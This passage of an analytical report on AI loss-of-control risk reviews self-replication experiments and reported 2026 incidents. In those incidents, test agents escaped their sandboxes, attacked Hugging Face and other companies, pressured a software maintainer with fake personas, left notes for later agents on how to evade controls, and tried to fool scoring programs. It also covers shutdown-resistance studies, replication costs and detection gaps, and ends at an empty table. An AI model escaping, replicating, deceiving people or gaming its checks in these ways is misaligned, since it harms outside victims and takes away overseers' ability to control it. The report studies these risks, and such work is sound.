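*Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) reports a later experiment at the Shanghai AI Laboratory. The researchers put 21 model variants in charge of an online service running on a cluster, a group of machines under common management. They told each model to keep the service available, but an automated process kept shutting down the service's running copies. The process would also shut down any new copies of the same kind, so the model had to set up a separate deployment that the process wasn't targeting.

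Claude 3.7 Sonnet did this in 70% of trials, DeepSeek-V3 in 50% and Claude Sonnet 4 in 40%. Fourteen of the 21 variants never did it. The published rates are all multiples of 10%, which is consistent with ten trials per variant. Many of the variants that failed still replicated often. Mistral Small launched new copies in every trial, but always inside the service that was shrinking. Gemini 2.5 Flash also launched copies in every trial, often far too many, but moved to safety in only 20%. Counting copies alone would therefore have greatly overstated these models' ability to survive.

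Even the successful models had not escaped in the sense used in this report. Their copies stayed in the same cluster, where an administrator could have deleted them. Claude and the other proprietary models could copy only the software that calls the model, because the weights stayed on their developers' computers. All the models were also carrying out their assigned task.

### Breaking in first

Pan's team and the Shanghai researchers gave the AI permission to use the machines it copied itself to. Palisade Research withheld that permission in *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (May 2026). A model had to find a flaw in a website on the target machine, use it to get login details, copy a set of weights across and start them running. Palisade told the model to do all of this and gave it the target's address. For the open-weight models, Palisade also split the work between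 two agents so that neither ran out of working memory.

The table covers attempts on the first target. The Claude and GPT models all copied the weights of Qwen3.5-122B because they could not access their own, and the Qwen models copied themselves.

| Model | Runs | Refusals | Working copies | Success rate, leaving out refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 (May 2025) | 36 | 0 | 2 | 6% |
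| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | 43 | 6 | 6 | 16% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 40 | 4 | 29 | 81% |
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | 50 | 3 | 0 | 0% |
| GPT-5.1 (November 2025) | 127 | 42 | 0 | 0% |
| GPT-5.4 (March 2026) | 82 | 46 | 12 | 33% |
| Qwen3.5-122B | 124 | 77 | 9 | 19% |
| Qwen3.5-35B | 26 | 1 | 0 | 0% |
| Qwen3.6-35B | 31 | 0 | 4 | 13% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 59 | 11 | 16 | 33% |

Claude's success rate rose from 6% to 81% in nine months, mostly because it got better at transferring a very large set of files and getting them to run. Better hacking contributed little, since Opus 4 had already gained full control of the target in all 36 of its runs. It transferred the weights in only eight of those runs and produced a working copy in two. The tests were designed to make breaking in easy. Each website had one simple flaw, none of the defences a real company would normally have, and login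 details stored where real websites rarely keep them.

A Claude model that wanted to preserve itself would have gained nothing from these runs, since it would have left a different model running in its place. To copy itself, it would first have to steal or recreate its own weights, which the models in *RepliBench* were weak at. Palisade also suggests that a frontier model could avoid the hardware problem by training a smaller model to imitate it or by using a substitute, though such a successor might not share its goals.

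Each copy took 30 to 60 minutes to make. In one run, the researchers gave Qwen3.6-27B a single instruction on a machine in Canada. It copied itself to a machine in the United States, and that copy made another in Finland, which made one in India, using a different security flaw to break in each time. The chain took 2 hours and 41 minutes, and the last copy was ready to continue when the researchers stopped it.

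That was a single demonstration. In separate tests, Palisade started Qwen3.5-122B from the saved state of an earlier success and measured its success rate on each target, which was 19% on the first, 9% on the second and 6% on the third. With one try at each, the chance of completing all three would be about 0.1%. But even at the lowest of these rates, an AI that can keep trying would need only about 17 attempts on average to make another copy of itself on an undefended machine. That would take between 8 and 17 hours if failures take as long as successes.

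Palisade's tests did not require the AI to search for servers it could copy itself to. Palisade thinks the main bottleneck to self-replication outside the laboratory would be finding servers that are reachable, vulnerable and equipped with suitable graphics processors, the chips that run most AI models.

Zhou and Freeman (2026), in *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter*, reported experiments at Anthropic that weaken this constraint. They looked at cheap internet-connected devices such as smart ovens and Android TV boxes. A model with 9 billion parameters got an AI model running on 8 of the 9 types of hardware they tried. Zhipu AI's GLM-5.2 and stronger models completed replication from start to finish. Models with 30 billion parameters or fewer could do many of the steps but made mistakes when combining them. Zhou and Freeman projected that small models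 would catch up by the end of 2026 if they kept improving at their past rate. The tests were simplified, and Deccan Chronicle's *AI Models May Soon Self-Replicate Without Access To Data Centers, Anthropic Warns* (2026) reports that the researchers had removed some security steps.

An AI spread over household devices would be hard to shut down because there is no central place to do it. But Zhou and Freeman expect such a population to take days to double. At three days per doubling, one copy would take a month to become about a thousand, so the AI would have to go undetected for far longer than Palisade's chain did. The devices could also hold only small models, so this is a route to escape for a modestly capable AI, and much less obviously for the most capable ones.

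### Two cautious assessments

Uuk and colleagues reviewed 19 studies in October 2026 and judged loss of control "weakly plausible". The phrase describes the quality and direction of the evidence, not an estimate of probability. Three of the reviewers assessed whether each study measured what it was supposed to, covered the whole capability, and produced results that would carry over to the real world. No study scored well on the last question.

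The reviewers gave autonomous replication a lower grade, "speculative", because they had two studies, one in which Pan and colleagues at Fudan University found replication and another, *RepliBench*, which found models falling short of it. These results are compatible. *RepliBench* included the theft of guarded weights, identity checks and long-term persistence, none of which the Fudan experiment required, so a model can easily pass the Fudan test and fail *RepliBench*. Under the review's scoring rules, one more positive study of similar quality would probably have raised the grade to "weakly plausible". Palisade's paper might have been that study, but the reviewers had stopped looking for candidates in August 2025 and assessed only systems available by the middle of that year.

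Tests of resistance to shutdown also received a rating of "weakly plausible", because models from several developers have interfered with attempts to replace them or shut them down. Most of these cases occurred in staged crises that left the models few other ways to pursue their goals.

In the International AI Safety Report of February 2026, Bengio and colleagues were more definite, writing that long-term autonomous operation was "not yet feasible". They said that agents consistently failed on longer tasks, lost track of their progress and often could not adapt to unexpected obstacles. They added that models could not reliably pass the identity checks needed to rent computing power, and that laboratory demonstrations were still far from robust persistence.

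Three months later, Palisade's chain ran for well over two hours without human help and dealt with a different obstacle at each step, so the statement about longer tasks no longer holds for work of that length. Bengio and colleagues also reported that the length of task an agent can complete had doubled about every seven months since 2019, but Palisade cites a newer estimate of roughly four months.

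The judgement on identity checks was already becoming outdated when it appeared. The accompanying chart of replication skills showed Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4o, both well behind the leading models by then. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025 already covered newer models. According to Palisade's paper, success on the institute's simplified replication tasks rose from 5% to 60% between 2023 and 2025. BABL AI's *UK Report Warns Frontier AI Capabilities Are Advancing Faster Than Safety Safeguards* says that models were getting better at passing identity checks. This doesn't show that they could pass them reliably, but it does make "cannot" too strong.

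The judgement on persistence has held up better. Some AI agents left their test environments in 2026, so escape is no longer only a laboratory result, but the newer replication experiments measured whether a copy would start, not how long it would last.

### Defenders, money and motive

None of these experiments included a person trying to find and remove the copies. The closest thing to an opponent was the automated process in the Shanghai tests, which never searched for the new deployment. Palisade points out that a replicating AI would produce signs that defenders could look for, such as very large file transfers and unusual use of graphics processors. But Palisade doubts that people would react in time, because making a new copy takes at most an hour, while the median company takes ten days to detect an intruder. The comparison is fair if the machine's owner is careless and many neighbouring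 machines are vulnerable, but less fair if a cloud company notices the first copy and warns everyone else. Researchers disagree about whether people could eradicate copies that had already spread.

Better experiments may not settle this. Uuk and colleagues suspect that responsible tests of the most dangerous capabilities can only be so realistic. For example, it would be irresponsible to release a replicating AI onto the internet to see how long it survives.

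An AI that passed all of these tests might also lack the money to keep its copies running, and so be unable to entrench itself. Palisade puts the cost of renting hardware for Qwen3.6-27B at $1 to $2 an hour, and for Qwen3.5-122B at $5 to $8. That comes to roughly $730 to $1,460 a month for each copy of the smaller model and $3,650 to $5,840 for each copy of the larger one. A hundred copies of the smaller model would need at least $73,000 a month. *RepliBench* showed that models could persuade simulated people to hand over some money, but that is far from earning this much every month. An AI could avoid rent by using stolen machines, but their owners might take them back.

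The experiments also provide very little evidence about whether an AI would try to replicate. Palisade and Pan and colleagues told their models to do so, and the Shanghai models were given a job that was easier with copies of themselves. Many models refused even when told to replicate. Qwen3.5-122B refused in 77 of its 124 runs against Palisade's first target, though its refusals were inconsistent and often disappeared when the researchers described the task as a competition or a safety test. The UK AI Security Institute had seen no spontaneous attempts at self-replication in its evaluations by the end of 2025.

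In one experiment that Palisade cites, researchers trained Claude 3 Opus on documents saying that its developer would retrain it to comply with harmful requests. When it had the chance, it copied out its own weights in 35% to 80% of trials, against 0.5% in the control condition. More recently, the UK AI Security Institute found that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra carried out unauthorised attacks in simulations more often than the company's earlier models. Such attempts are evidence of what a model will do under pressure, but it is harder to interpret a test in which a model makes none. Models increasingly recognise tests, and one that planned to escape would have good reason to behave until the test was over.

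## AI agents that left their test environments in 2026

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that AI agents it was testing had got onto the internet and broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Over the next few weeks Anthropic, Meta and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) disclosed that agents in their tests had acted against real people or companies, and a security firm reported that a model from the Chinese company Moonshot had got out of its sandbox. Unlike in most of the replication experiments, nobody had asked the agents to do this, and people eventually stopped them. The dates therefore give some idea of how long it takes to stop such agents.

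### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can find and exploit software flaws. OpenAI ran them in sandboxes without direct internet access and switched off the filters that normally stop its models from hacking. Most ran on an unreleased research model that OpenAI had trained to be very persistent, and a few ran on GPT-5.6 Sol.

On 12 May, during a training run, an agent left a note in a store of software packages that many agents shared, asking whether anyone had a file it needed. Other agents found such notes and began to answer them. By 26 May some agents had reached the internet, and around that time an OpenAI team saw an agent using both the message board in the store and the forbidden internet connection. On 27 June a security tool raised an alert, which responders traced to agents passing messages through the store. The staff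 on call advised that there was no need to stop the test. On 4 July the agents' traffic knocked the store offline, and an investigation then showed that they had administrator control of it. OpenAI replaced the store with a clean copy on 6 July.

Testing resumed the next day. Agents were back on the internet just after midnight UTC on 8 July, less than two days after the clean copy went into service, and they had a new message board by that afternoon. They first took data from Hugging Face's servers early on 11 July. Over the next two days they ran commands on 41 of its production machines, gained administrator-level access to one of its computing clusters and downloaded four private code repositories. Hugging Face shut them out on 13 July and announced the break-in on 16 July.

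OpenAI did not connect the attack with its own agents until 20 July. An alert at 12:03 UTC on 19 July, about separate activity inside OpenAI's own network, led it to the connection. Responders began stopping the tests at 17:37 that day. In the five and a half hours after the alert, agents read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for OpenAI's security monitoring tool, and took full control of one of the underlying machines. At 17:34, they also solved one of the challenges OpenAI had set them.

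In the first hours of 20 July, responders removed 22 administrator accounts that the agents had created and disabled 311 repositories that the agents had used for messages. Staff reported that the research model's whole family had been shut down by 23 July, but six days later OpenAI found one more version running and stopped it.

### How long the agents were loose

Some reports said the agents were loose for four days, which is about right by one measure of the attack and much too low by others.

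| Period (times in UTC) | From | To | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actions that Hugging Face could reconstruct | 9 July, 02:28 | 13 July, 14:14 | about 4½ days |
| Agents inside Hugging Face's systems | 11 July | 13 July | about 2½ days |
| From regaining the internet to OpenAI's alert | 8 July, 00:06 | 19 July, 12:03 | about 11½ days |
| From that alert to the first stopped tests | 19 July, 12:03 | 19 July, 17:37 | 5 hours 34 minutes |
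| From the first message to the first stopped tests | 12 May, 17:06 | 19 July, 17:37 | 68 days |

The first two lengths come from Hugging Face's analysis of about 17,600 actions, as quoted by skybrian, in *A technical timeline of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face*. The others follow from OpenAI's dates. No single agent was active throughout the longer periods, because test runs kept ending and new ones starting.

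The claim that the agents left one another messages for months is also roughly right. attacksurfaceai, a newsletter, repeats an anonymous OpenAI insider's allegation that agents left notes telling future versions of themselves how to evade the company's controls. That is weak evidence by itself, but OpenAI's timeline shows something similar. On 19 July, agents running on a different unreleased model found a signing key that earlier agents had left behind and used it to create a new administrator credential. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) also reports this. Replacing the store on 6 July wiped the first board, so the messages did not form one unbroken record.

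By the usual measure, dwell time ended on about 26 May, when OpenAI's staff or tools first noticed something wrong. They noticed something wrong again on 27 June and 5 July, but the agents carried on for weeks after the first detection because, as OpenAI acknowledges, the leaders responsible for incident response did not see how significant the messages were. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* put the gap between the first problematic behaviour and OpenAI's realisation at a week or more, which is a low estimate. Even counting only from 8 July, the gap was 12 days, and Hugging Face contacted the FBI during that time.

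### What the agents were trying to do

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, sent two of its staff and a Redwood Research researcher to OpenAI to study the agents' messages and recorded reasoning. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that about 1,200 agents were on the main message board and that about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face.

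The agents were trying to pass the test. OpenAI says the attack was an attempt to steal solutions, but METR thinks the agents were mainly trying to learn how the scoring program worked so that they could fool it. In METR's sample of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour, this was the main motive for around 60, while roughly 30 were mainly looking for solutions or other agents' records.

Many of the agents had tasks that were probably impossible. ExploitGym has 898 tasks, including 198 that no model has ever solved, and 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board were among those 198. The attack was also unnecessary for earning full marks. Within hours of setting up the board, agents had worked out how to generate the secret codes that counted as proof of success, and they could have submitted those. OpenAI had never set up a second check on how agents obtained the codes,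 but the agents had read the paper describing ExploitGym and believed there would be one.

The agents showed little sign of wanting to survive. Some agreed to experiments that would probably ruin or end their own runs, because the results would help the others. One that still had a large budget reasoned, "Our own utility maybe already near zero. Sacrifice rational." But agents did try to keep the project going. The one that started the main board handed its notes to a newcomer with the same task and more time left. A group of near-identical agents can pursue a goal for much longer than any one member lasts, so a lack of individual self-preservation is only modestly reassuring.

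The agents' cooperation is also relevant to Carlsmith's doubt about whether AIs would rebel together. METR saw almost no free-riding, even though the agents had different tasks and often gained nothing from helping. However, about 95% of the agents in the attack were copies of one model, and OpenAI had trained its models to work in teams, so the result is weaker evidence about AIs from rival developers.

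Many agents recognised that attacking Hugging Face was outside their task, and at least one refused to take part. In roughly 1,300 records, METR found between three and six agents that considered alerting a human and none that did. These counts are uncertain because METR relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models in the attack, to read most of the material. The investigation stopped at 13 July, so it does not cover the agents' motives during the later break-in at OpenAI.

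### Tests with an open connection

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that the company searched 141,006 of its own test runs in response to OpenAI's disclosure and found six in which Claude models had broken into the real systems of three organisations. The models could reach the internet without crossing any barrier because a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the firm that supplied the tests, had left the connection open. Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access.

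The earliest incidents date from April. Anthropic began its review on 23 July, halted all its hacking tests that day and identified all three incidents the next day. The earliest incidents had gone unnoticed for at least 12 weeks, including by the two victims that Anthropic was able to reach. The models were active only while their tests ran, not throughout those 12 weeks.

In four runs, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared its name with the fictional target. It obtained login credentials and access to a database containing several hundred rows of real data. In all four runs it realised that the system was real, but this never led it to stop.

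Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that stayed online for about an hour, and 15 real systems ran it. One belonged to a security company, and Claude took the company's credentials and used them to get further into its systems. To publish the package, Claude had needed an email address. Getting one seemed to require a phone number, which cost money. Claude tried and failed to get the money in several ways, then found an email provider it could use without paying. Models in *RepliBench* also struggled with money and identity checks, but here these obstacles only slowed Claude down.

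An unreleased research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application. It stopped by itself when it concluded that the company was real.

The reports about Meta and Moonshot are much less detailed and do not give enough dates for a timeline. Meta confirmed to Fortune (2026) that one of its models had exploited a vulnerability after a testing company accidentally gave it internet access. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) quotes a Meta spokesperson who blamed a misconfiguration by Irregular, which was also the supplier in Anthropic's case. The Meta and Anthropic incidents are therefore not independent evidence of how often models do this.

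The American firm Frontier Security told reporters that Moonshot's Kimi K3 got past a test sandbox, according to Reuters' *Chinese startup Moonshot's AI model breaks out of testing environment*. The OECD's *Chinese AI Model Kimi K3 Escapes UK Cybersecurity Sandbox* (2026), a machine-written database entry, adds that the model reached the internet through a configuration flaw and caused no direct harm. Frontier Security worried mainly that criminals could use the same skill, since anyone can use Kimi K3. That danger comes from people, and it is little evidence of what the model would do for itself.

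### The UK AI Security Institute's study

AISI gave its agents internet access. Its *Incident Report* (2026) covers 122 runs of hacking exercises with seven models. In 10 of those runs (8%), agents took 19 actions outside the scope of the exercise. The rate differed widely between models. Mythos 5 took 17 of the actions, in 9 of its 43 runs, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in 1 of its 35 runs. The nine Mythos 5 runs are not fully independent, because one agent left accounts and instructions that later agents found and used.

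In the most serious case, Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a public software project. It invented several people to put pressure on the project's maintainer, and when someone challenged the code in public, it edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. The maintainer rejected the code. AISI called this its clearest example of an agent using sustained, potentially deceptive behaviour against a real person without instructions to do so, according to Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again*.

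The agents acted between 25 and 28 July, so they had up to about three days before anyone noticed. On the morning of 28 July, a general security monitor flagged unusual traffic, and within an hour staff had ended every run and isolated the machines. By then the agents had some fake accounts and material on the code-sharing site GitHub, and GitHub helped AISI remove them.

### How close the agents came to escape

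None of the well-documented cases was a full escape. Agents sent commands to outside machines, but the models themselves stayed where they were. Anthropic found no attempt by Claude to copy itself out, AISI states that its incident was "not a case of a model escaping", and OpenAI lists no theft of model weights among the key events. On 19 July, OpenAI's agents had wide access inside the company that held their weights, so the lack of any recorded attempt to take them is fairly good evidence that the agents did not aim to escape that day.

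The Hugging Face attack also shows how much the agents still depended on OpenAI. At around 01:30 on 12 July, a large share of the runs ended at once, including the attack's most important coordinators, for reasons METR could not establish. Activity dropped sharply, more than a day before Hugging Face locked out the remaining agents. OpenAI may thus have ended much of the attack without knowing it was under way, whereas copies that had escaped to other computers would have kept going.

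The agents came somewhat closer to entrenchment than to escape. At various times they held administrator accounts, a key for creating new ones, access passes valid for a year, an outside storage account and a hijacked cloud machine. Some of these would have outlasted any single agent if left alone. But they gave the agents access to other people's computers, not computing power of their own, and the agents had no income. The defenders could tolerate the disruption of taking everything back. OpenAI rebuilt the affected cluster and stopped training and running the research model, which is about as disruptive as the mildest class of response in Gruetzemacher's scheme. The only evidence about dominance in these cases is that large numbers of agents can organise themselves quickly.

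The timings are more worrying than the aims. In Palisade's experiments, a model needed at most an hour to set up a working copy on an undefended machine. An agent that had obtained its own weights could have done that several times in the five and a half hours between OpenAI's alert and its first response, let alone in the 11½ days before the alert. Entrenchment would have been harder, because at the three-day doubling time assumed earlier for household devices, one copy would have become only about 14 in 11½ days.

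Future agents may have less time before being detected. OpenAI says the monitoring it has since introduced would have alerted its security team more than a day before the Hugging Face breach. But these agents did not try very hard to hide from people. Their traffic caused an outage, and METR found that they mostly tried to deceive automated checks. Disclosed incidents also exclude any that nobody has found, so they probably understate how long the best-hidden activity lasts.

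### Faulty tests or a warning about the models

The innocent explanation for these incidents is that testers created the conditions for them. They switched off safety filters, set impossible tasks, and in several cases gave the agents internet access. AISI had not told its agents to keep away from real people. Anthropic regards its own cases as closer to an operational failure than to a failure of alignment, the effort to make models act as their developers intend. OpenAI found that the instructions and software from its public ChatGPT product can make a model more than 100 times less likely to attack infrastructure during ExploitGym.

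This explains how the agents got the opportunity better than it explains why they took it. OpenAI's agents had to defeat real barriers, and many knew they were breaking the rules. Anthropic says that when Claude recognised a real system, it carried on because it assumed the system was part of the challenge. But by the company's own account, Opus 4.7 reasoned that way in only two of its four runs. AISI found that impossible tasks did not fully explain the behaviour either, since some agents went out of bounds even when they had what they needed to solve the exercise properly. OpenAI's training seems to have made the problem worse, because it rewarded models for solving tasks by tampering with their surroundings. Such tampering became more common over the course of one training run that helped produce the research model.

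Anthropic is somewhat encouraged that its newest model was the one that stopped, but it warns against concluding much from three uncontrolled cases. That model stopped only after it had broken into a real company's systems.

The incidents are good evidence that some models will deceive people and break into computers to finish an assigned task, but they provide almost no evidence that models value survival for its own sake. However, the tests lasted only hours or days, so Carlsmith's point about time horizons implies that the agents had little reason to care what happened afterwards.

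### The official response

AISI cut off all access to the models on the day it found the problem and briefed the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, according to the law firm Pinsent Masons. By October, OpenAI was facing questions in Australia. According to a report from the country's parliament, quoted by Willison (2026), OpenAI's chief strategy officer described new monitoring that lets staff halt training if a model goes online improperly. He said OpenAI had put it in place since "the Medicare breach".

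The European Commission enforces the EU AI Act's rules on general-purpose models. But the Act exempts developers' research and testing before a model goes on the market, so it may not cover some of these tests.

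## The record of cyberattacks: how long damage lasts and how long intruders stay

In 2026, AI agents got loose in only a handful of cases, and for weeks or months at most. Human attackers have a much longer record. Governments and criminals have cut off electricity, wiped companies' computers and hidden in other people's networks. In the best-documented attacks, the damage lasted between an hour and about a month, but some hidden intruders stayed for years. An AI seeking dominance would need to cause long disruptions, whereas one that only wanted to escape would mostly need to stay hidden.

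### Why temporary damage wins so little

The best-known sceptical argument is in *The Myth of Cyberwar* (2013) by the political scientist Erik Gartzke. He was responding to American officials who had warned of a "cyber Pearl Harbor", and his argument is about states and terrorists.

He begins with motive. Almost anyone could hurt almost anyone else. A driver waiting at a crossing could kill the pedestrians in front of the car, but drivers hardly ever do, because they would gain nothing from it. So someone who predicts that hackers will switch off a country's power has to explain what the hackers would gain, as well as show that they could do it.

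Gartzke argues that an attacker can use force either to conquer, by seizing territory, people or resources, or to coerce, by making the victim give way to avoid further harm. He thinks cyberattacks are poor tools for both.

Cyberattacks are poor at conquest because most of the damage is temporary. Engineers restore the power, the airport reopens, and the victim is about as strong as before. Gartzke calls this a "soft kill". Cutting an army's communications makes it easier to defeat, but the attacker still needs an army to defeat it. He imagines Japanese aircraft attacking Pearl Harbor with "delay bombs" that disable ships for hours, days or possibly weeks. Japan would have started a total war and gained almost nothing, unless it had an invasion force ready to land on the American mainland. The attacker has to do something permanent before the victim recovers.

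Cyberattacks are hard to use for coercion because they depend on secrecy. A threat works only if the victim believes it, and the most convincing proof is to reveal the weakness, which the victim can then fix. Gartzke therefore calls cyber weapons "use and lose" capabilities. Stealth aircraft make better threats, because knowing that they exist does little to help anyone shoot them down. Anonymity also makes coercion harder, because the victim cannot tell whom to surrender to or whether the demands will stop.

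Gartzke concludes that cyberattacks mostly help those who are already strong. A country that no army could invade has little to fear from a cyberattack alone. By the same reasoning, a misaligned AI with no physical force could black out a continent, but people might restore power within a few weeks and would have a strong reason to hunt it down.

Joshua Rovner (2021), in *Warfighting in Cyberspace*, adds practical reasons to doubt that a cyberattack can bring quick victory. Unlike an artillery shell, which can hit any building, a cyber weapon must fit the exact configuration of its target. The attacker needs detailed intelligence, which the defender can unknowingly make useless with a routine update or a new firewall setting. Even a flood in the server room could have the same effect. These problems get worse in war, when defenders are alert and have set up backup communications.

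An attacker might turn to civilian power and water systems, which are easier to hit, hoping that frightened people would demand peace. Between the world wars, the Italian air theorist Giulio Douhet expected bombing cities to have that effect. Civilians in the Second World War proved much tougher than he predicted, and Rovner sees no clear reason why civilians today would be weaker against hackers. Rovner concedes that there has not yet been a war between great powers with advanced cyber forces.

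Two of Rovner's strategic dilemmas would also apply to an AI. An attack that breaks up the enemy's chain of command may leave nobody with the authority to make peace and enforce it, and an AI that wanted people to leave it alone would need a government with that authority. An easy victory also makes the winner's promises hard to believe, because the winner could easily attack again. Salib and Goldstein found a similar obstacle to a truce between humans and AIs.

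### What happened in Ukraine

Russia's war on Ukraine is the largest test of the sceptics' view so far. CSIS's *Cyber Operations during the Russo-Ukrainian War*, a study from a Washington think tank, counts 28 Russian cyber campaigns or incidents against Ukraine between 2000 and 2020. None caused lasting physical damage or won a concession, and none scored above 5 on a severity scale from 0 to 10, where 10 means mass deaths. The total against all of Russia's rivals was 113, and these won only one concession. Recorded intrusions rose by 75% around the time of the full-scale invasion in 2022, but their average severity fell.

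The count includes only attacks that somebody noticed and publicly attributed to Russia. This is a serious gap for espionage but matters less for coercion, because an attack that nobody noticed could hardly have forced anyone to give way. The small number of cases is a bigger problem for judging the risk of a rare catastrophe. If each of the 28 cases had carried an independent 5% chance of one, there would still have been about a 24% chance of seeing none.

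Wilde (2024), in *Russia's Countervalue Cyber Approach*, argues that Russia's attacks on civilian systems backfired because they strengthened Ukrainian resolve and brought in a great deal of Western technical help. He describes how Russian military intelligence used up its long-running hidden access to Kyivstar, Ukraine's largest mobile operator, to knock the network offline in late 2023, but Kyivstar restored service within days.

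Ukraine withstood cyberattacks partly because it had help from outsiders, including Microsoft, Google and US Cyber Command, whose own systems were mostly working. An AI that attacked many countries at once would leave fewer people free to help, so Ukraine's experience probably makes recovery from a worldwide attack look easier than it would be.

### The case for taking cyberattacks more seriously

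Gartzke says cyberwar is unlikely to be the "final arbiter" of conflicts between states. Smeets (2018), in *The Strategic Promise of Offensive Cyber Operations*, objects that almost no military capability would meet that standard. Armies, navies and air forces rarely win wars alone either. This is a good defence of cyber units as part of a state's armed forces, but it is weaker for an AI that has no other forces, because the AI would still need something besides cyberattacks to win.

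Smeets also disputes that the damage has to be brief. An attacker could copy a victim's data, wipe the original, and offer to return the copy once the victim complied. It could also flood a country's networks with traffic from thousands of hijacked computers and stop whenever it chose. Such attacks would work somewhat like economic sanctions. Smeets acknowledges that physical damage is hard to reverse on demand, and that damage confined to computers may be too mild to make a government comply.

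Criminals have shown that a milder version works. Ransomware gangs encrypt a victim's data and demand payment for the key. In 2021 one gang extracted about $4.4 million from Colonial Pipeline, an American fuel company, even though the gang's members were anonymous and neither side could take the other to court. *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026), a summary of a year's investigations by Google's security firm Mandiant, reports that gangs now target backups and the systems that control access, so that victims must either pay or rebuild. Gartzke's doubts about anonymous coercion therefore apply more to political demands than to demands for money. An AI trying to entrench itself would need money for hardware, and it could rent a lot of hardware with a few ransoms.

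Healey, in *Cyber Effects in Warfare* (2024), argues that a short delay can be decisive if that is all the attacker needs. For example, China might slow American forces for just long enough to achieve limited aims in Taiwan, and then present the result as a fait accompli. Smeets describes a case from September 2007, when non-stealth Israeli aircraft bombed a Syrian nuclear reactor while Syria's air defences displayed a false picture of the sky. The deception had to last only as long as the raid, which destroyed the reactor permanently. Both examples still fit Gartzke's rule, since ships or aircraft cause the lasting effects.

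Healey's other concern is that computers share flaws. A flaw in common software could at once disable every ship that runs it, whereas a bomb destroys only one. The NotPetya malware of 2017 exploited a weakness that had been present in every Windows computer until a few months earlier. He also thinks the outcome of any given cyberattack is very hard to predict, so defenders might easily stop 99 attacks and lose everything to the next.

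### The 2026 war with Iran

The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026. At a Department of War briefing two days later, General Dan Caine, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, said that US Cyber Command and Space Command had been the "first movers", disrupting Iran's ability to see, communicate and respond. American forces then struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. Caine was describing his own side's success, but the sequence is what Gartzke would expect, because aircraft and missiles turned a temporary disruption into permanent damage. Louise Marie Hurel of the Royal United Services Institute, a British defence think tank, told Business Insider that people had once considered cyber operations decisive on their own but increasingly saw them as support for other forces.

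Iran's cyber response was weaker than many analysts had expected. CSIS's *How Will Cyber Warfare Shape the U.S.-Israel Conflict with Iran?* predicted that the strikes would open a new phase of cyber escalation. Iranian cyber activity grew over time, but Aybars Tuncdogan, writing for the Modern War Institute at West Point, judges that it had little strategic effect. Iran may have held back against the United States for fear of provoking a larger war, but that fear cannot explain its poor results against Israel, with which it was already exchanging missiles.

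Tuncdogan attributes this to preparation. Serious cyberattacks usually depend on access that the attacker has built up over months or years, which makes them more like espionage than gunfire. He describes a fictional team trying to sabotage a weapons factory. It studies job advertisements and suppliers' websites and gets into an email account. The account doesn't give the team access to the factory's inner systems, but it reveals new targets, which the team then researches. If the defenders notice, the team may lose most of its progress. The United States and Israel had prepared in this way in Iran long before the war, and reportedly used Iranian cameras and communications networks to find targets. Iran had to do much of its preparation while its enemies were on high alert.

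A misaligned AI that began looking for weaknesses only after people had moved to shut it down would face the same problem as Iran. One that had already spent a year hidden in the right networks would be much better prepared, so a long dwell time could make a later disruption window more damaging.

### How long outages have lasted

| Attack | What failed | For how long | How service came back |
|---|---|---|---|
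| Georgia, August 2008 | The National Bank's electronic services | 11 days | The bank resumed the services it had suspended |
| Ukraine's power grid, December 2015 | Almost 60 substations, cutting off more than 230,000 people | Several hours | Staff switched the power back on by hand |
| Ukraine's power grid, December 2016 | Electricity in part of Kyiv | About an hour | Staff switched the power back on by hand |
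| NotPetya, June 2017 | Computers at many firms, including the shipping company Maersk | About 10 days for Maersk's main rebuild | Maersk reinstalled about 4,000 servers and 45,000 PCs |
| Colonial Pipeline, May 2021 | A pipeline carrying much of the US East Coast's fuel | 5 days to restart, about 8 to return to normal | The company restarted the pipeline, which it had shut down itself as a precaution |
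| Kyivstar, December 2023 | Ukraine's largest mobile network | Days | The company restored the network |
| Stryker, March 2026 | A medical device maker's ordering, manufacturing and shipping | 2 to 3 weeks for most of it, up to 4 for the rest | The company rebuilt its systems, and British hospitals got an interim ordering system |

The power cuts were the shortest disruptions, although people tend to fear grid attacks most. Ukrainian engineers could bypass the computers and operate the switches by hand. Companies took longer to recover when attackers had wiped large numbers of office computers.

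The attack on Stryker is the most recent case and caused the longest disruption. Handala, a group backed by Iran, struck on 11 March. According to Cybersecurity Dive, it wiped thousands of staff devices by misusing the Microsoft tool Stryker used to manage them. The group claimed to have erased more than 200,000 systems. MassDevice (2026) reports that electronic ordering and most manufacturing were back by late March, and that Stryker declared its manufacturing network fully operational on 9 April. Stryker did not expect the attack to change its forecast for the year. The Soufan Center (2026), a security research group, took the attack as evidence that Iran still had high-end offensive capability.

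Most of these outages lasted longer than the disruption windows they created. Stryker's engineers were presumably responding on the first day, as were the police and the American government, whose phones still worked. The attacks on Georgia came closest to creating a real disruption window, because they made it harder for the government to react and communicate in the first days of a Russian invasion, but Healey does not consider them decisive.

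On the other hand, these attacks mostly came one at a time. A company rebuilding alone can hire specialists and buy new machines. If ten thousand companies needed the same specialists in the same week, many would have to wait, and some of their suppliers, banks and phone companies might be waiting too. A coordinated attack could therefore cause a longer outage than any in the table. The table also covers famous cases, which are not a random sample of attacks.

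### How long intruders have stayed

| Case | What lasted | How long |
|---|---|---|
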